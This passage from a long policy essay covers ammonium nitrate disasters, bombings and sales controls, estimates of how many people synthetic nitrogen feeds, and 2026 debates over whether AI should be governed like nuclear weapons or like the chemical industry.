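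| West, Texas, April 2013 | About 30 tons exploded | 15 | Fire in a wooden storage building |
| Beirut, August 2020 | 2,750 tons in store since 2013 | At least 235 | Fire in a port warehouse |

These accidents killed more than 1,400 people in all. The amount of fertilizer poorly predicts the number of deaths, which also depended on how many people were nearby.

After Oppau, manufacturers coated the grains to stop them sticking together, so that nobody would need to blast them apart. But according to the French Ministry of Environment, an organic coating contributed to the explosion at Texas City and to another at the French port of Brest the same year.

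The Toulouse plant began as the state ammonia works that France built with BASF's help. It exploded on the eightieth anniversary of the Oppau explosion. French courts eventually accepted that workers had accidentally brought a chlorine product into contact with waste ammonium nitrate, though the company disputed this.

In West, Texas, volunteer firefighters responded to what looked like an ordinary fire at a farm supplier. Twelve emergency responders and three members of the public died, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the final report of the US accident investigators. BIC Magazine's *Texas fertilizer plant tragedy blamed on poor awareness plan* says that homes and businesses had spread closer to the site without residents learning of the danger. The Synergist's *CSB* (2016) reports that the investigators called American storage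 rules a "patchwork" and found that neither the federal workplace safety agency nor the environmental agency adequately regulated the fertilizer.

In Beirut, senior officials had received repeated warnings about the warehouse. The FBI later estimated that only about 550 tonnes of the ammonium nitrate had exploded, leaving it unclear whether the rest had scattered or had disappeared beforehand. Naharnet's *Nassar says port blast indictment expected within 60-90 days* (2026) reports that nobody had been held accountable by the sixth anniversary. According to Yeni Şafak's *Beirut port blast case nears indictment after six years*, a public prosecutor then submitted a 270-page opinion that brought the case closer to indictment.

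### Why bombers wanted it

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, used fertilizer in many of its largest bombs. On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh used ammonium nitrate in the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. His accomplice Terry Nichols had bought the fertilizer under a false name from a farm co-operative in Kansas. The product was legal, and federal law did not require the seller to check his identity.

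Fertilizer was also much cheaper than commercial explosives, and large orders were normal. The undiluted product is about 34.5 per cent nitrogen, so a farmer who spreads 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare over 50 hectares needs about 14.5 tonnes a year. A much smaller order would not have surprised a dealer.

### Making the fertilizer weaker

Governments have tried to make ammonium nitrate fertilizer harder to detonate and to check who buys it. The usual way to make it harder to detonate is to add calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. The resulting fertilizer, calcium ammonium nitrate, usually contains about 27 per cent nitrogen. The European Union requires manufacturers to show that grades with more nitrogen resist detonation in a standard test.

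Nobody has found a way to remove the danger completely. After the Oklahoma City bombing, American researchers tried to make the fertilizer inert, but a spokeswoman for the Fertilizer Institute, an industry group, said this had proved impossible (MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011)). The task is difficult because the nitrate that feeds plants also supplies the oxygen for an explosion.

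Northern Ireland used dilution as a security measure for decades. In 1972 the authorities restricted concentrated ammonium nitrate to licence holders, and most farmers used a diluted form instead. The IRA learned to make bombs from the diluted form too, and in the 1990s it set off huge ones in London's financial district. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), by an American expert committee, concludes that the narrow controls let the IRA change its tactics and still cause as much damage as before. The committee ranked 28 chemicals by their usefulness to bombers and put both the diluted and undiluted fertilizers in its highest-priority group.

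Dilution is easier to defend as protection against accidents than against bombings, because armed groups can adapt to a new product. The five accidents above also killed far more people than the Oklahoma City bomb.

### Checking buyers

The four schemes in the table differ mainly in how much a buyer has to prove.

| Scheme | Who can buy the concentrated fertilizer | What the seller has to do | Status in 2026 |
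|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1972 rules | Licence holders | Check the licence | Newer licensing rules from 2014 apply, alongside the EU regulation |
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Businesses and farmers | Check the customer's trade and intended use, and report suspicious orders within 24 hours | In force |
| Australian licensing | Licence holders who have passed a security check | Sell only to licence holders and keep records | In force |
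| US proposal of 2011 | Registered buyers whose names are not on a terrorist watchlist | Check the registration and photo ID, keep records for two years and report thefts | Still a proposal |

The EU rules bar the general public from buying products with more than 16 per cent nitrogen from ammonium nitrate. The ban also covers the diluted fertilizer that the IRA used. A farmer counts as a professional user and needs no licence, but must tell the seller what the product is for. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), the rules have applied since 1 February 2021. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to evaluate them.

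Australia's federal and state governments agreed on stricter controls on ammonium nitrate in 2004. Anyone who makes, imports, stores, transports, sells or uses it needs permission, and farmers must show why they need it. The controls also cover most of the diluted fertilizer. Mining companies, the main buyers in Australia, already had licensed explosives stores, so the scheme was probably easier to introduce there than in a country where most buyers were farmers.

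A check on the buyer's occupation only helps if it distinguishes real farmers from people posing as farmers. In Norway, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farm business and bought fertilizer through it. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011, and he then murdered 69 others on the island of Utøya. A rule that let farmers buy fertilizer without a licence might well have let him buy it too, unless the seller had questioned the order.

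Reports from suspicious staff have had at least one clear success. In 2004 employees at a London storage depot told police about a customer's ammonium nitrate. Police secretly replaced it with a harmless substance, and in 2007 a court convicted five men of plotting to cause explosions. The security service was already watching members of the group, so the report may not have been decisive.

Ammonium nitrate can still cause harm after a lawful sale, as it has in India. The country has required licences for it since 2012, but in November 2025 police found nearly three tonnes in rented rooms near Delhi. The next day a car carrying part of that stockpile exploded near the Red Fort, killing 15 people. Four days later, some of the seized material detonated while forensic officials were examining it, killing nine. Mint's *Centre moves to tighten ammonium nitrate transport rules after Delhi blast*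 reports that the government published draft rules in February 2026 to clarify whether the sender or the recipient is responsible for a shipment.

### The unfinished American programme

After the Oklahoma City bombing, the US government and the fertilizer industry set up a voluntary system for reporting thefts and suspicious buyers. In December 2007, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. Federal rules already covered the security of some chemical sites, but Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) notes that they did not control sales or transfers.

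The department published its proposal in August 2011. The Fertilizer Institute had called regulation necessary, but it soon objected to the amount of information businesses would have to provide, as Chemical Processing's *The Fertilizer Institute Comments on the Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) reports. The department also found it hard to show that the programme was worth its cost. Mercatus Center's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* says the department put a monetary value on the costs but not on the benefits. Rules against terrorism often have this problem, because nobody knows how many attacks they would prevent.

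Officials then commissioned more research and asked for further comments in 2019. CISA, the cybersecurity and infrastructure agency that took over the work, still calls the scheme a "proposed regulatory program" on its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* page. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical site rules lapse in July 2023.

### Did restrictions prevent attacks?

The restrictions made some chemicals harder to get. The European Commission (2018) said less of the restricted material was on sale to the public after the EU's first common rules took effect. The National Academies also found preliminary evidence that European authorities had become better able to investigate suspicious incidents. But neither finding shows how many attacks the rules prevented.

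Terrorists still used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019, according to a European Commission report published by EU Monitor. They relied mainly on chemicals other than ammonium nitrate. The fertilizer controls may have pushed them towards those chemicals, but they carried their bombs in bags, so they would have had little use for tonnes of fertilizer even without the controls.

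The American record is just as hard to interpret. The National Academies reported in 2018 that the country had seen no large truck bombing since the attacks of 1993 and 1995, even though the federal sales programme had never started. Voluntary reporting may have helped, but such attacks were so rare before 1995 that their absence afterwards is weak evidence about the effect of any particular policy.

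The committee's strongest conclusion was that a rule for ammonium nitrate alone would not reduce the threat enough, because bombers could use something else. It recommended considering several chemicals together and paying more attention to shops and online sellers. For example, exploding-target kits for shooting practice were on sale even though none of the fertilizer's producers sold it to the kits' makers, and the committee could not trace how the chemical reached the kits. Most American explosives incidents involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks materials. An attacker could also use guns, knives or vehicles.

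The committee compared a ban on retail sales, licences, a register of purchases, and stronger voluntary measures, and found that none was clearly best. Stricter rules would do more to keep chemicals from attackers, but they would also cost legitimate users more and might encourage attackers to switch to other methods.

### The cost to farmers

To supply 100 kilograms of nitrogen, a farmer needs about 290 kilograms of the concentrated fertilizer or 370 kilograms of the diluted form, so dilution means 28 per cent more material to transport, store and spread. Tariffs can add to the price of the diluted form. Carolina Journal's *Global turmoil threatens fertilizer supply chain* says that the United States exempted most fertilizers from tariffs in November 2025, but not calcium ammonium nitrate.

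Licensing takes up farmers' time and may leave them with fewer suppliers, since a small dealer may stop stocking a product that requires secure storage and extra records. Farmers can switch to urea, which is much harder to detonate, but urea left on the soil surface in warm, dry weather can lose a good deal of its nitrogen to the air as ammonia.

The National Academies looked mainly at controls on non-commercial buyers, partly to avoid these costs. Such controls would spare most farms, but sellers would need a reliable way to recognize commercial customers, which European countries have found difficult.

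## How many people nitrogen fertilizer feeds, and what that argues

Anyone who wants to restrict ammonia or its products has to consider how many people eat because of them. The best-known estimate comes from Vaclav Smil, who concluded in *Nitrogen and food production* (2002) that the Haber process provided "the very means of survival" for about 40 per cent of humanity. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) put the share at 44 per cent in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. If it was still 48 per cent in 2023, when the world had about 8.1 billion people, synthetic nitrogen was feeding about 3.9 billion of them.

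More recent figures add little new evidence. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) extends the series to 2023 by assuming that the share stayed at 48 per cent after 2008. It cites an estimate of 3.8 billion people for 2019 as consistent with this. Erisman likewise noted that his result agreed with Smil's. He also cites a more independent estimate, based on long-term field experiments and national statistics, that mineral nitrogen fertilizer accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the growth in crop yields.

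### Two ways to work it out

Smil's first method was to add up the nitrogen reaching cropland from each source. In the mid-1990s the world's cropland received about 170 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, 78 million of it from synthetic fertilizer and the rest from nitrogen-fixing bacteria, manure, crop residues, rain and irrigation water. Allowing for uncertainty in these amounts, Smil attributed 44 to 51 per cent of the crops' nitrogen to fertilizer.

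Protein is about 16 per cent nitrogen, so a share of the nitrogen in food is also roughly a share of its protein. Crops, whether people ate them directly or fed them to animals, supplied about 85 per cent of the protein in human diets. Pastures and fish supplied the rest. The calculation is then:

low estimate: 0.44 × 0.85 = 0.37

high estimate: 0.51 × 0.85 = 0.43

Smil (1999), in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, a lecture, gives the same range of 37 to 43 per cent.

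This method assumes that crops take up nitrogen from fertilizer as readily as nitrogen from other sources. Field studies suggest they take it up less readily, which would lower the estimate. But some of the nitrogen in manure and crop residues came from fertilizer applied in an earlier season, and counting that nitrogen as fertilizer would raise the estimate.

The second method starts from land. In 1900 farmers used almost no manufactured nitrogen and fed 1.625 billion people from about 850 million hectares, or 1.9 people per hectare. At that rate, the 1.5 billion hectares under cultivation in the late 1990s would have fed 2.9 billion people. Grazing and fisheries would have raised the total to 3.2 billion, or 53 per cent of the population at the time, on the sparse diet of 1900. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same land would have fed only 40 per cent.

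But using the yields of 1900 also removes the gains from better seeds, machinery and irrigation, so this method credits fertilizer with too much. Erisman corrected for this by assuming that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000 without extra nitrogen. He estimated that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Raising 1.9 by 20 per cent gives 2.3, which is 53 per cent of 4.3. That leaves 47 per cent for nitrogen fertilizer, very close to his published figure. The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 per cent, which nobody can measure directly.

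### Diet, waste and legumes

The first method also shows what could replace some of the fertilizer. If crops supply 85 per cent of the protein for a world of 8 billion people, and synthetic nitrogen supplies half of the crops' share, then losing synthetic nitrogen would remove 42.5 per cent of the world's protein. The remaining 57.5 per cent would feed 4.6 billion people at the present average per person. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, then of combining the three changes that help.

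| Assumption | People fed without synthetic nitrogen |
|---|---|
| Present diet, waste and crops | 4.6 billion |
| Richer diet, with 25% more protein nitrogen per person | 3.7 billion |
| Plainer diet, with 25% less | 6.1 billion |
| Waste of food after purchase falls from 10% to 5% | 4.9 billion |
| Legumes raise the crops' other nitrogen by 20% | 5.3 billion |
| Plainer diet, less waste and more legumes together | 7.4 billion |

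Diet matters most, but the combined result is optimistic. Smil thought that equal sharing and frugal diets would let the world cut its harvests by only about 10 per cent. Even then, he wrote, ammonia synthesis would have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in the harvest. Legumes such as beans and clover host bacteria that fix nitrogen, but they need land, and a field of clover that a farmer ploughs in as manure grows no grain that season.

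### Fed by fertilizer or alive because of it

These figures split the present food supply according to the source of its nitrogen. They don't predict how many people would die without fertilizer. If it disappeared, people would eat less meat, plant more legumes and plough more land, and some of the people fertilizer now feeds would still have food.

Smil made this distinction himself. Rich countries used about 35 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, and he thought they could cut their use by half or even two-thirds, equal to 17 to 23 per cent of world use, and still eat adequately. Much of their fertilizer went into producing meat, dairy products and grain for export. In poorer countries, he estimated, at least 2.2 billion people depended on synthetic nitrogen for a barely sufficient diet. This is the better figure for how many people needed it to survive in the 1990s, and it also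 happens to be close to 40 per cent of the world's population.

Deaths could also exceed what the average suggests, because food goes to those who can pay for it. About 815 million people were undernourished in the late 1990s even though the world produced enough protein for everyone. In a sudden shortage, rich countries could keep buying grain for their animals while poor families went hungry.

Erisman estimated that nitrogen fertilizer had supported about 4 billion of the people born since 1908. If the Haber process had never existed, populations would have grown more slowly, and many of those people would never have been born.

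### Sri Lanka's ban

Sri Lanka tried to do without synthetic fertilizer in 2021. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa had promised a ten-year move to organic farming, but in late April his government announced an immediate ban on imports of synthetic fertilizers and pesticides. The country was short of foreign currency, so the government probably also wanted to spend less on imports. After farmers protested, it relaxed the ban in October and lifted it in late November.

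The rice crop already in the ground suffered little, partly because farmers still had stocks of fertilizer. The main crop, sown that autumn and harvested in early 2022, came to about 1.9 million tonnes by official figures, down more than a third from 3.1 million a year earlier. Tea bushes live for decades and respond more slowly. Tea output fell by about a sixth, from about 300 million kilograms in 2021 to 250 million in 2022.

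The ban was clearly a major cause of the poor rice harvest, but the loss of nitrogen can't be separated from the ban's other effects. Farmers also lost phosphate, potash, weedkillers and insecticides, and there was not enough organic fertilizer to replace what they had used. By the time the ban ended, world fertilizer prices were very high and the government had little money for subsidies. Fuel shortages disrupted farming and transport in 2022, which probably explains part of the fall in tea. The wider economic collapse had other causes, including foreign debt, tax cuts and the loss of tourists during the pandemic.

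Sri Lanka got through the shortage by importing rice grown with fertilizer in other countries, which the whole world could not do. On the other hand, its farmers had only months to adapt. A gradual reduction would have given them time to build up organic supplies and find out which fields could be farmed with less fertilizer.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 a war in the Gulf disrupted the nitrogen supply of many countries. The Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to shipping at the end of February, and the price of urea fertilizer roughly doubled within weeks, according to the food policy institute IFPRI. The Gulf normally exports about a third of the urea traded worldwide. AsiaOne's *Iran war fertiliser squeeze could spell trouble for next year's grain harvests* reported in April that the world had lost at least 2 million tonnes of urea production. Urea is 46 per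 cent nitrogen, so the loss was about 0.9 million tonnes of nitrogen, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's annual nitrogen fertilizer use.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2026) expected world nitrogen fertilizer production to fall over the year. Fertilizer was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June. By September, urea and ammonia prices were returning to pre-war levels even though the strait was still closed, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026).

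The effect on food has so far been small. In December, FAO (2026) forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 3 billion tonnes, 1.7 per cent below the previous year's record. Fertilizer was only one possible cause of the drop. WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026) reports that FAO attributed a 2.5 per cent fall in rice largely to poor profit margins and weather linked to El Niño. Caithness Business' *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026) notes that northern growers had already secured much of their fertilizer before prices rose. A larger effect may appear later, since high costs were already discouraging planting for 2027.

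The shock also showed that many countries have replaced dependence on Chilean nitrate with dependence on imported fertilizer and gas. Rural 21, an agricultural magazine, gives estimates that 1.07 billion people rely on imported fertilizer for their food and that another 710 million rely on fertilizer their own countries make from imported gas.

### Nitrogen that misses the crop

Most fertilizer nitrogen never reaches people. Erisman writes that in 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the Haber process, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy products and meat. Some of the rest leaves the field as ammonia gas, some washes out as nitrate, and farm animals excrete much of what they eat. Bacteria turn about 40 per cent of the lost fertilizer nitrogen back into harmless nitrogen gas. The remainder can do damage first as air pollution, then in a forest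 or meadow, and then in a river.

The flow of nitrogen from land to coastal waters has doubled since pre-industrial times. The nitrogen feeds algae, and when the algae die, the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water. Fish and crabs must leave or suffocate. The best-known of these dead zones forms each summer in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Mississippi carries nitrogen and phosphorus from Midwestern farms. Between 2020 and 2025 its measured size ranged from about 5,000 to 17,000 square kilometres.

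Fertilizer also warms the climate in two main ways. Making ammonia with coal or natural gas causes about 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security*. In the field, soil bacteria turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, which warms the planet about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. If 1 per cent of 100 million tonnes of nitrogen escapes in this form, the resulting 1.57 million tonnes of nitrous oxide are equivalent to about 420 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or a little under 1 per cent of world emissions. Together, production and use account for roughly 2 per cent.

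Farming without fertilizer would harm the environment too. At the 1900 rate of 1.9 people fed per hectare, 8 billion people would need about 4.2 billion hectares of cropland, nearly three times the area in use around 2000. Much of the extra land would have to come from forests and grassland.

### Total and marginal benefit

Ammonia synthesis feeds nearly half of humanity, which is an overwhelming argument against abolishing it but a much weaker one against regulating it. A regulation rarely puts the whole benefit at risk, so the case against it depends on the marginal benefit, the part that would be lost because of that particular rule.

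Suppose, with invented figures, that fertilizer is worth $1,000 billion a year and that accidents and misuse cost $10 billion.

| Policy | Benefit lost | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish fertilizer | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $990 billion |
| A control that costs 0.2% of the benefit | $2 billion | $5 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| A control that costs 2% of the benefit | $20 billion | $5 billion | Loss of $15 billion |

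The first control is worth having even though the technology it restricts is enormously valuable. The second preserves 98 per cent of the benefit but is still not worth having. The total benefit matters because a small percentage of a very large benefit can be more than the harm a control prevents. Supporters of rules on fertilizer sales, for example, have to show that the rules cost farmers little in absolute terms.

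The last tonne of fertilizer usually does much less good than the first. Smil estimates that fields in early twentieth-century China received about 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from manure and legumes and supported 5.5 people per hectare. By about 2000, farmers were adding nearly 200 kilograms of manufactured nitrogen per hectare and supporting just over 10 people, though those people ate better. American maize growers harvested 42 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen in 1980 and 57 in 2000, so they needed about a quarter less nitrogen for the same grain. A rule that encouraged such savings could reduce pollution without reducing the harvest.

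The same mistake can make a technology look worse than it is. Erisman links nitrogen from the Haber process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. But armies had Chilean nitrate and cyanamide before they had much synthetic ammonia, and many of those people would have died in war even without the Haber process. This makes the deaths it added as hard to count as the lives.

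In 1910 nobody could have made either calculation. Even in his Nobel lecture a decade later, Haber predicted only that demand for fixed nitrogen would rise from a few hundred thousand tons a year to "millions of tons". Demand eventually passed 100 million tons, and he did not foresee the dead zones. An official deciding then whether to restrict the process would have had to guess at both its benefits and its harms, as officials now do with AI.

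Most of the gain in food came much later. By the late 1990s the world used about 23 times as much nitrogen fertilizer as in 1950, when fewer than half of American maize fields received any. A restriction that officials imposed in 1910 and lifted a few years later would therefore have reduced the food supply only slightly, unless it also delayed the later growth in fertilizer use. A permanent ban could have deprived billions of people of food, and the officials who imposed it could not have known that.

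## Should AI be governed like the chemical industry or like the bomb?

Officials cannot yet measure the benefits and harms of AI, so in 2026 people on all sides argued from comparisons with older technologies. The argument started with a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not allow two uses of them: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, so it turned to Anthropic's rival OpenAI and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

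The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a judge in California found one to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

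### The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The business analyst Ben Thompson took the comparison seriously in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have good reason to destroy it. In his view, if AI becomes as important as Amodei expects, Anthropic is building a source of power that could rival the military. Thompson concluded that Anthropic must leave decisions about use to Congress and the President, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

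Ben Thompson was predicting how a state would behave, and he did not want Anthropic destroyed. He accepted that current models were not powerful enough to rival the military. He also supports open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter a copy, because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, which few people would say of warheads. He used the nuclear comparison mainly to show Anthropic what its own claims implied. A think tank aligned with President Trump later similarly cited the company's warnings about AI in court to support the government. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* describes the filing.

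Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected the leading companies to merge into a national project, perhaps on the model of defence contractors, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

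Aschenbrenner had other reasons besides the size of the danger. He argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence might decide a war. Elected governments have courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. The boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves failed the first time anyone tested them. No company can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service without government help, and a spy who copies a model has all of it. Companies racing each other would also struggle to slow down for safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead could wait a few months. Aschenbrenner doubted that a government would do all this well, but thought the alternatives were worse.

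He also answered people who point to AI's civilian uses. Nuclear technology had them too, he argued, and Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. Private companies could likewise sell civilian superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed. This is a serious reply, because a technology can have thousands of harmless uses and still have one that determines who governs.

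The economist Noah Smith gave a more general reason in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that every state insists on a monopoly of force because a state that cannot defeat a private army cannot make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, for example, but not a tank with a working main gun. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, no government, democratic or not, will leave it with a company. Smith also thought AI had recently become more like a weapon because agents can carry out long tasks on their own, while earlier chatbots could only give advice. He also raised an objection to his argument. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, but the public may own cars because the economy depends on them.

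### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel agreed that the military could refuse to buy from a supplier that kept a veto over its operations. He objected to the government's attempt to ruin the supplier. His case for leaving AI in private hands has three premises, the last of which he does not state:

1. AI is not a self-contained weapon. It is more like industrialization, which changed the whole economy.
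2. Industrialization also produced terrible weapons, and free societies dealt with them by banning or regulating particular uses, without taking control of industry.
3. Governments should treat AI like the technology it most resembles.

He concludes that governments should ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and should not take over the technology.

Patel adds that several companies can build advanced AI, so a government that dislikes one company's terms can go to another, as the Department of War did when it turned to OpenAI. He agrees that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, that organization should not be a private company. But he expects a competitive market in which almost anyone can match today's best models within a year.

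That forecast helps his case against seizing a company but makes a ban harder to enforce, because somebody will be willing to supply AI for the banned use. Patel accepts this for surveillance. He estimates that AI could examine a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the price keeps falling tenfold each year, the annual cost will be $300 million two years later. Some company will take the contract, so he wants laws that forbid the government to use AI in this way, which the government would have to enforce against itself.

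He also distrusts the kind of regulator that could enforce such bans on companies. He argues that officials could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish a company whose model criticized the president's tariffs or refused to help with surveillance. He admits he does not know how to design rules that would prevent this.

### A factory, dynamite and leaded petrol

On 27 March, in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, another journalist, Derek Thompson (2026), asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why people used the nuclear comparison to justify export controls and international cooperation, but nobody concluded from it that private companies should not build AI. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave the factory. As an example, he said Anthropic had worked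 for years with the US nuclear security agency to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology, so that the company could avoid releasing that knowledge.

Clark thought this was a new problem because earlier industries had made specific things for specific purposes. Bayer's Leverkusen dye works is a good counterexample because its equipment was all-purpose. Clark's image therefore fits the chemical industry better than he suggests, which supports Patel's argument. But the comparison does not settle who should decide what leaves the factory, which was the question in the contract dispute.

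Andrew Miller compared AI directly with industrial chemistry in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024). He drew a different lesson from each product.

| Product | How it did harm | Miller's lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | Armies used it as a weapon | Prepare international agreements to stop dangerous AI from spreading |
| Dynamite | Soldiers and assassins used a construction tool | Make AI widely available, especially for defence |
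| Leaded petrol | Drivers used it as intended and spread lead everywhere | Listen to critics before a product becomes standard |

Patel's proposed ban on weapon uses would not have affected leaded petrol, because the harm came from ordinary driving. General Motors began selling the fuel in the 1920s, and although the physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that it endangered public health, it remained standard for about fifty years. Miller's examples of similar harms from AI include hiring software that discriminates against women and chatbots that make lonely people more isolated.

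His history of mustard gas is less reliable. He writes that the world outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, only twelve years after a laboratory accident showed what mustard gas could do. But the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of such weapons. The ban on making and stockpiling them took effect in 1997, 84 years after the accident.

### Why critics reject the nuclear model

Several AI executives have called for an international AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear materials. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons this would not work. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also needs no scarce material comparable to enriched uranium or plutonium. And even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of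 an AI model depends on how good it is.

AI's closest equivalent to uranium is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. Horowitz and Kahn point to large-scale smuggling of chips into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. In their view, export controls delay competitors but also give them a reason to find substitutes. Germany found a substitute when it lost its supply of Chilean nitrate and expanded the Haber process, though chips may take much longer to replace than nitrate did.

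Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt existing bodies that set standards in particular fields. One of their models is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Requiring such approval is much stricter than banning harmful uses, so a person can reject the nuclear model without accepting Patel's alternative.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject non-proliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain a technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to stop the spread of AI would have to restrict open-weight models, and then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They note that the United States once restricted encryption software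 and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks whatever tools the attackers have. Examples include repairing software faster, helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic biology. Automated tools have long been better than people at finding software flaws, and defenders have used them well even though they were freely available to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet. Gas masks had a similarly mixed record, since they worked well against chlorine and phosgene but could not stop mustard gas from burning the skin. Resilience is still worth having, but how much it helps depends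 on the weapon.

All these critics allow an exception for superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn think it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but consider this unproven. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that non-proliferation might be necessary if AI became superintelligent. Aschenbrenner thought ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one developer will gain a lead that nobody can overcome.

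Chemistry offers only limited guidance on how much a small lead in AI would matter. Germany led by about a year in mustard gas but lost the war. But mustard gas could not help chemists invent the next weapon, while Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up AI research, which could make a small lead grow.

### Did governments only ban the uses?

Patel's second premise describes the present fairly well. Chemical companies in most countries are private, and nearly every government has renounced poison gas. But governments have gone well beyond banning harmful uses. After the First World War, the Allies inspected German plants, American officials seized German patents, and Britain and the United States protected their own dye makers. After the Second World War, the occupying powers limited German output and broke up IG Farben. Exporting countries still require licences to export weapons precursors.

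Patel could reply that governments took many of these measures against a defeated enemy, often for commercial reasons, and that some did little to control weapons. That is fair about the patents and tariffs, but it does not apply to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments open their own countries' civilian plants to inspection in peacetime.

The Geneva Protocol was closer to what Patel proposes, since it banned a use and left the industry alone. It had no inspectors, and countries kept to it mostly when their enemies could retaliate. In 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention began requiring companies to declare ordinary chemicals and admit inspectors, which gave governments their first regular way to check on the industry. A ban on uses therefore came to need a permanent organization with access to private companies, and Patel fears governments would abuse that kind of power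 over AI. The Convention's negotiators reduced that danger by limiting what inspectors could see and having them work for an international body.

Chemical weapons are also a favourable example for Patel. He mentions them alongside aerial bombardment and nuclear weapons, which governments treated differently. Air forces still drop bombs in almost every major war. Governments kept nuclear weapons for themselves and control the materials needed to make them. High explosives, the main weapon to come out of the ammonia works, killed far more soldiers than gas did, and no major power gave them up.

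Governments found gas easier to renounce because it had given them little military advantage. They may readily ban uses of AI they don't want, such as helping terrorists make weapons. Surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses at issue in the Anthropic dispute, are much more attractive to them.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

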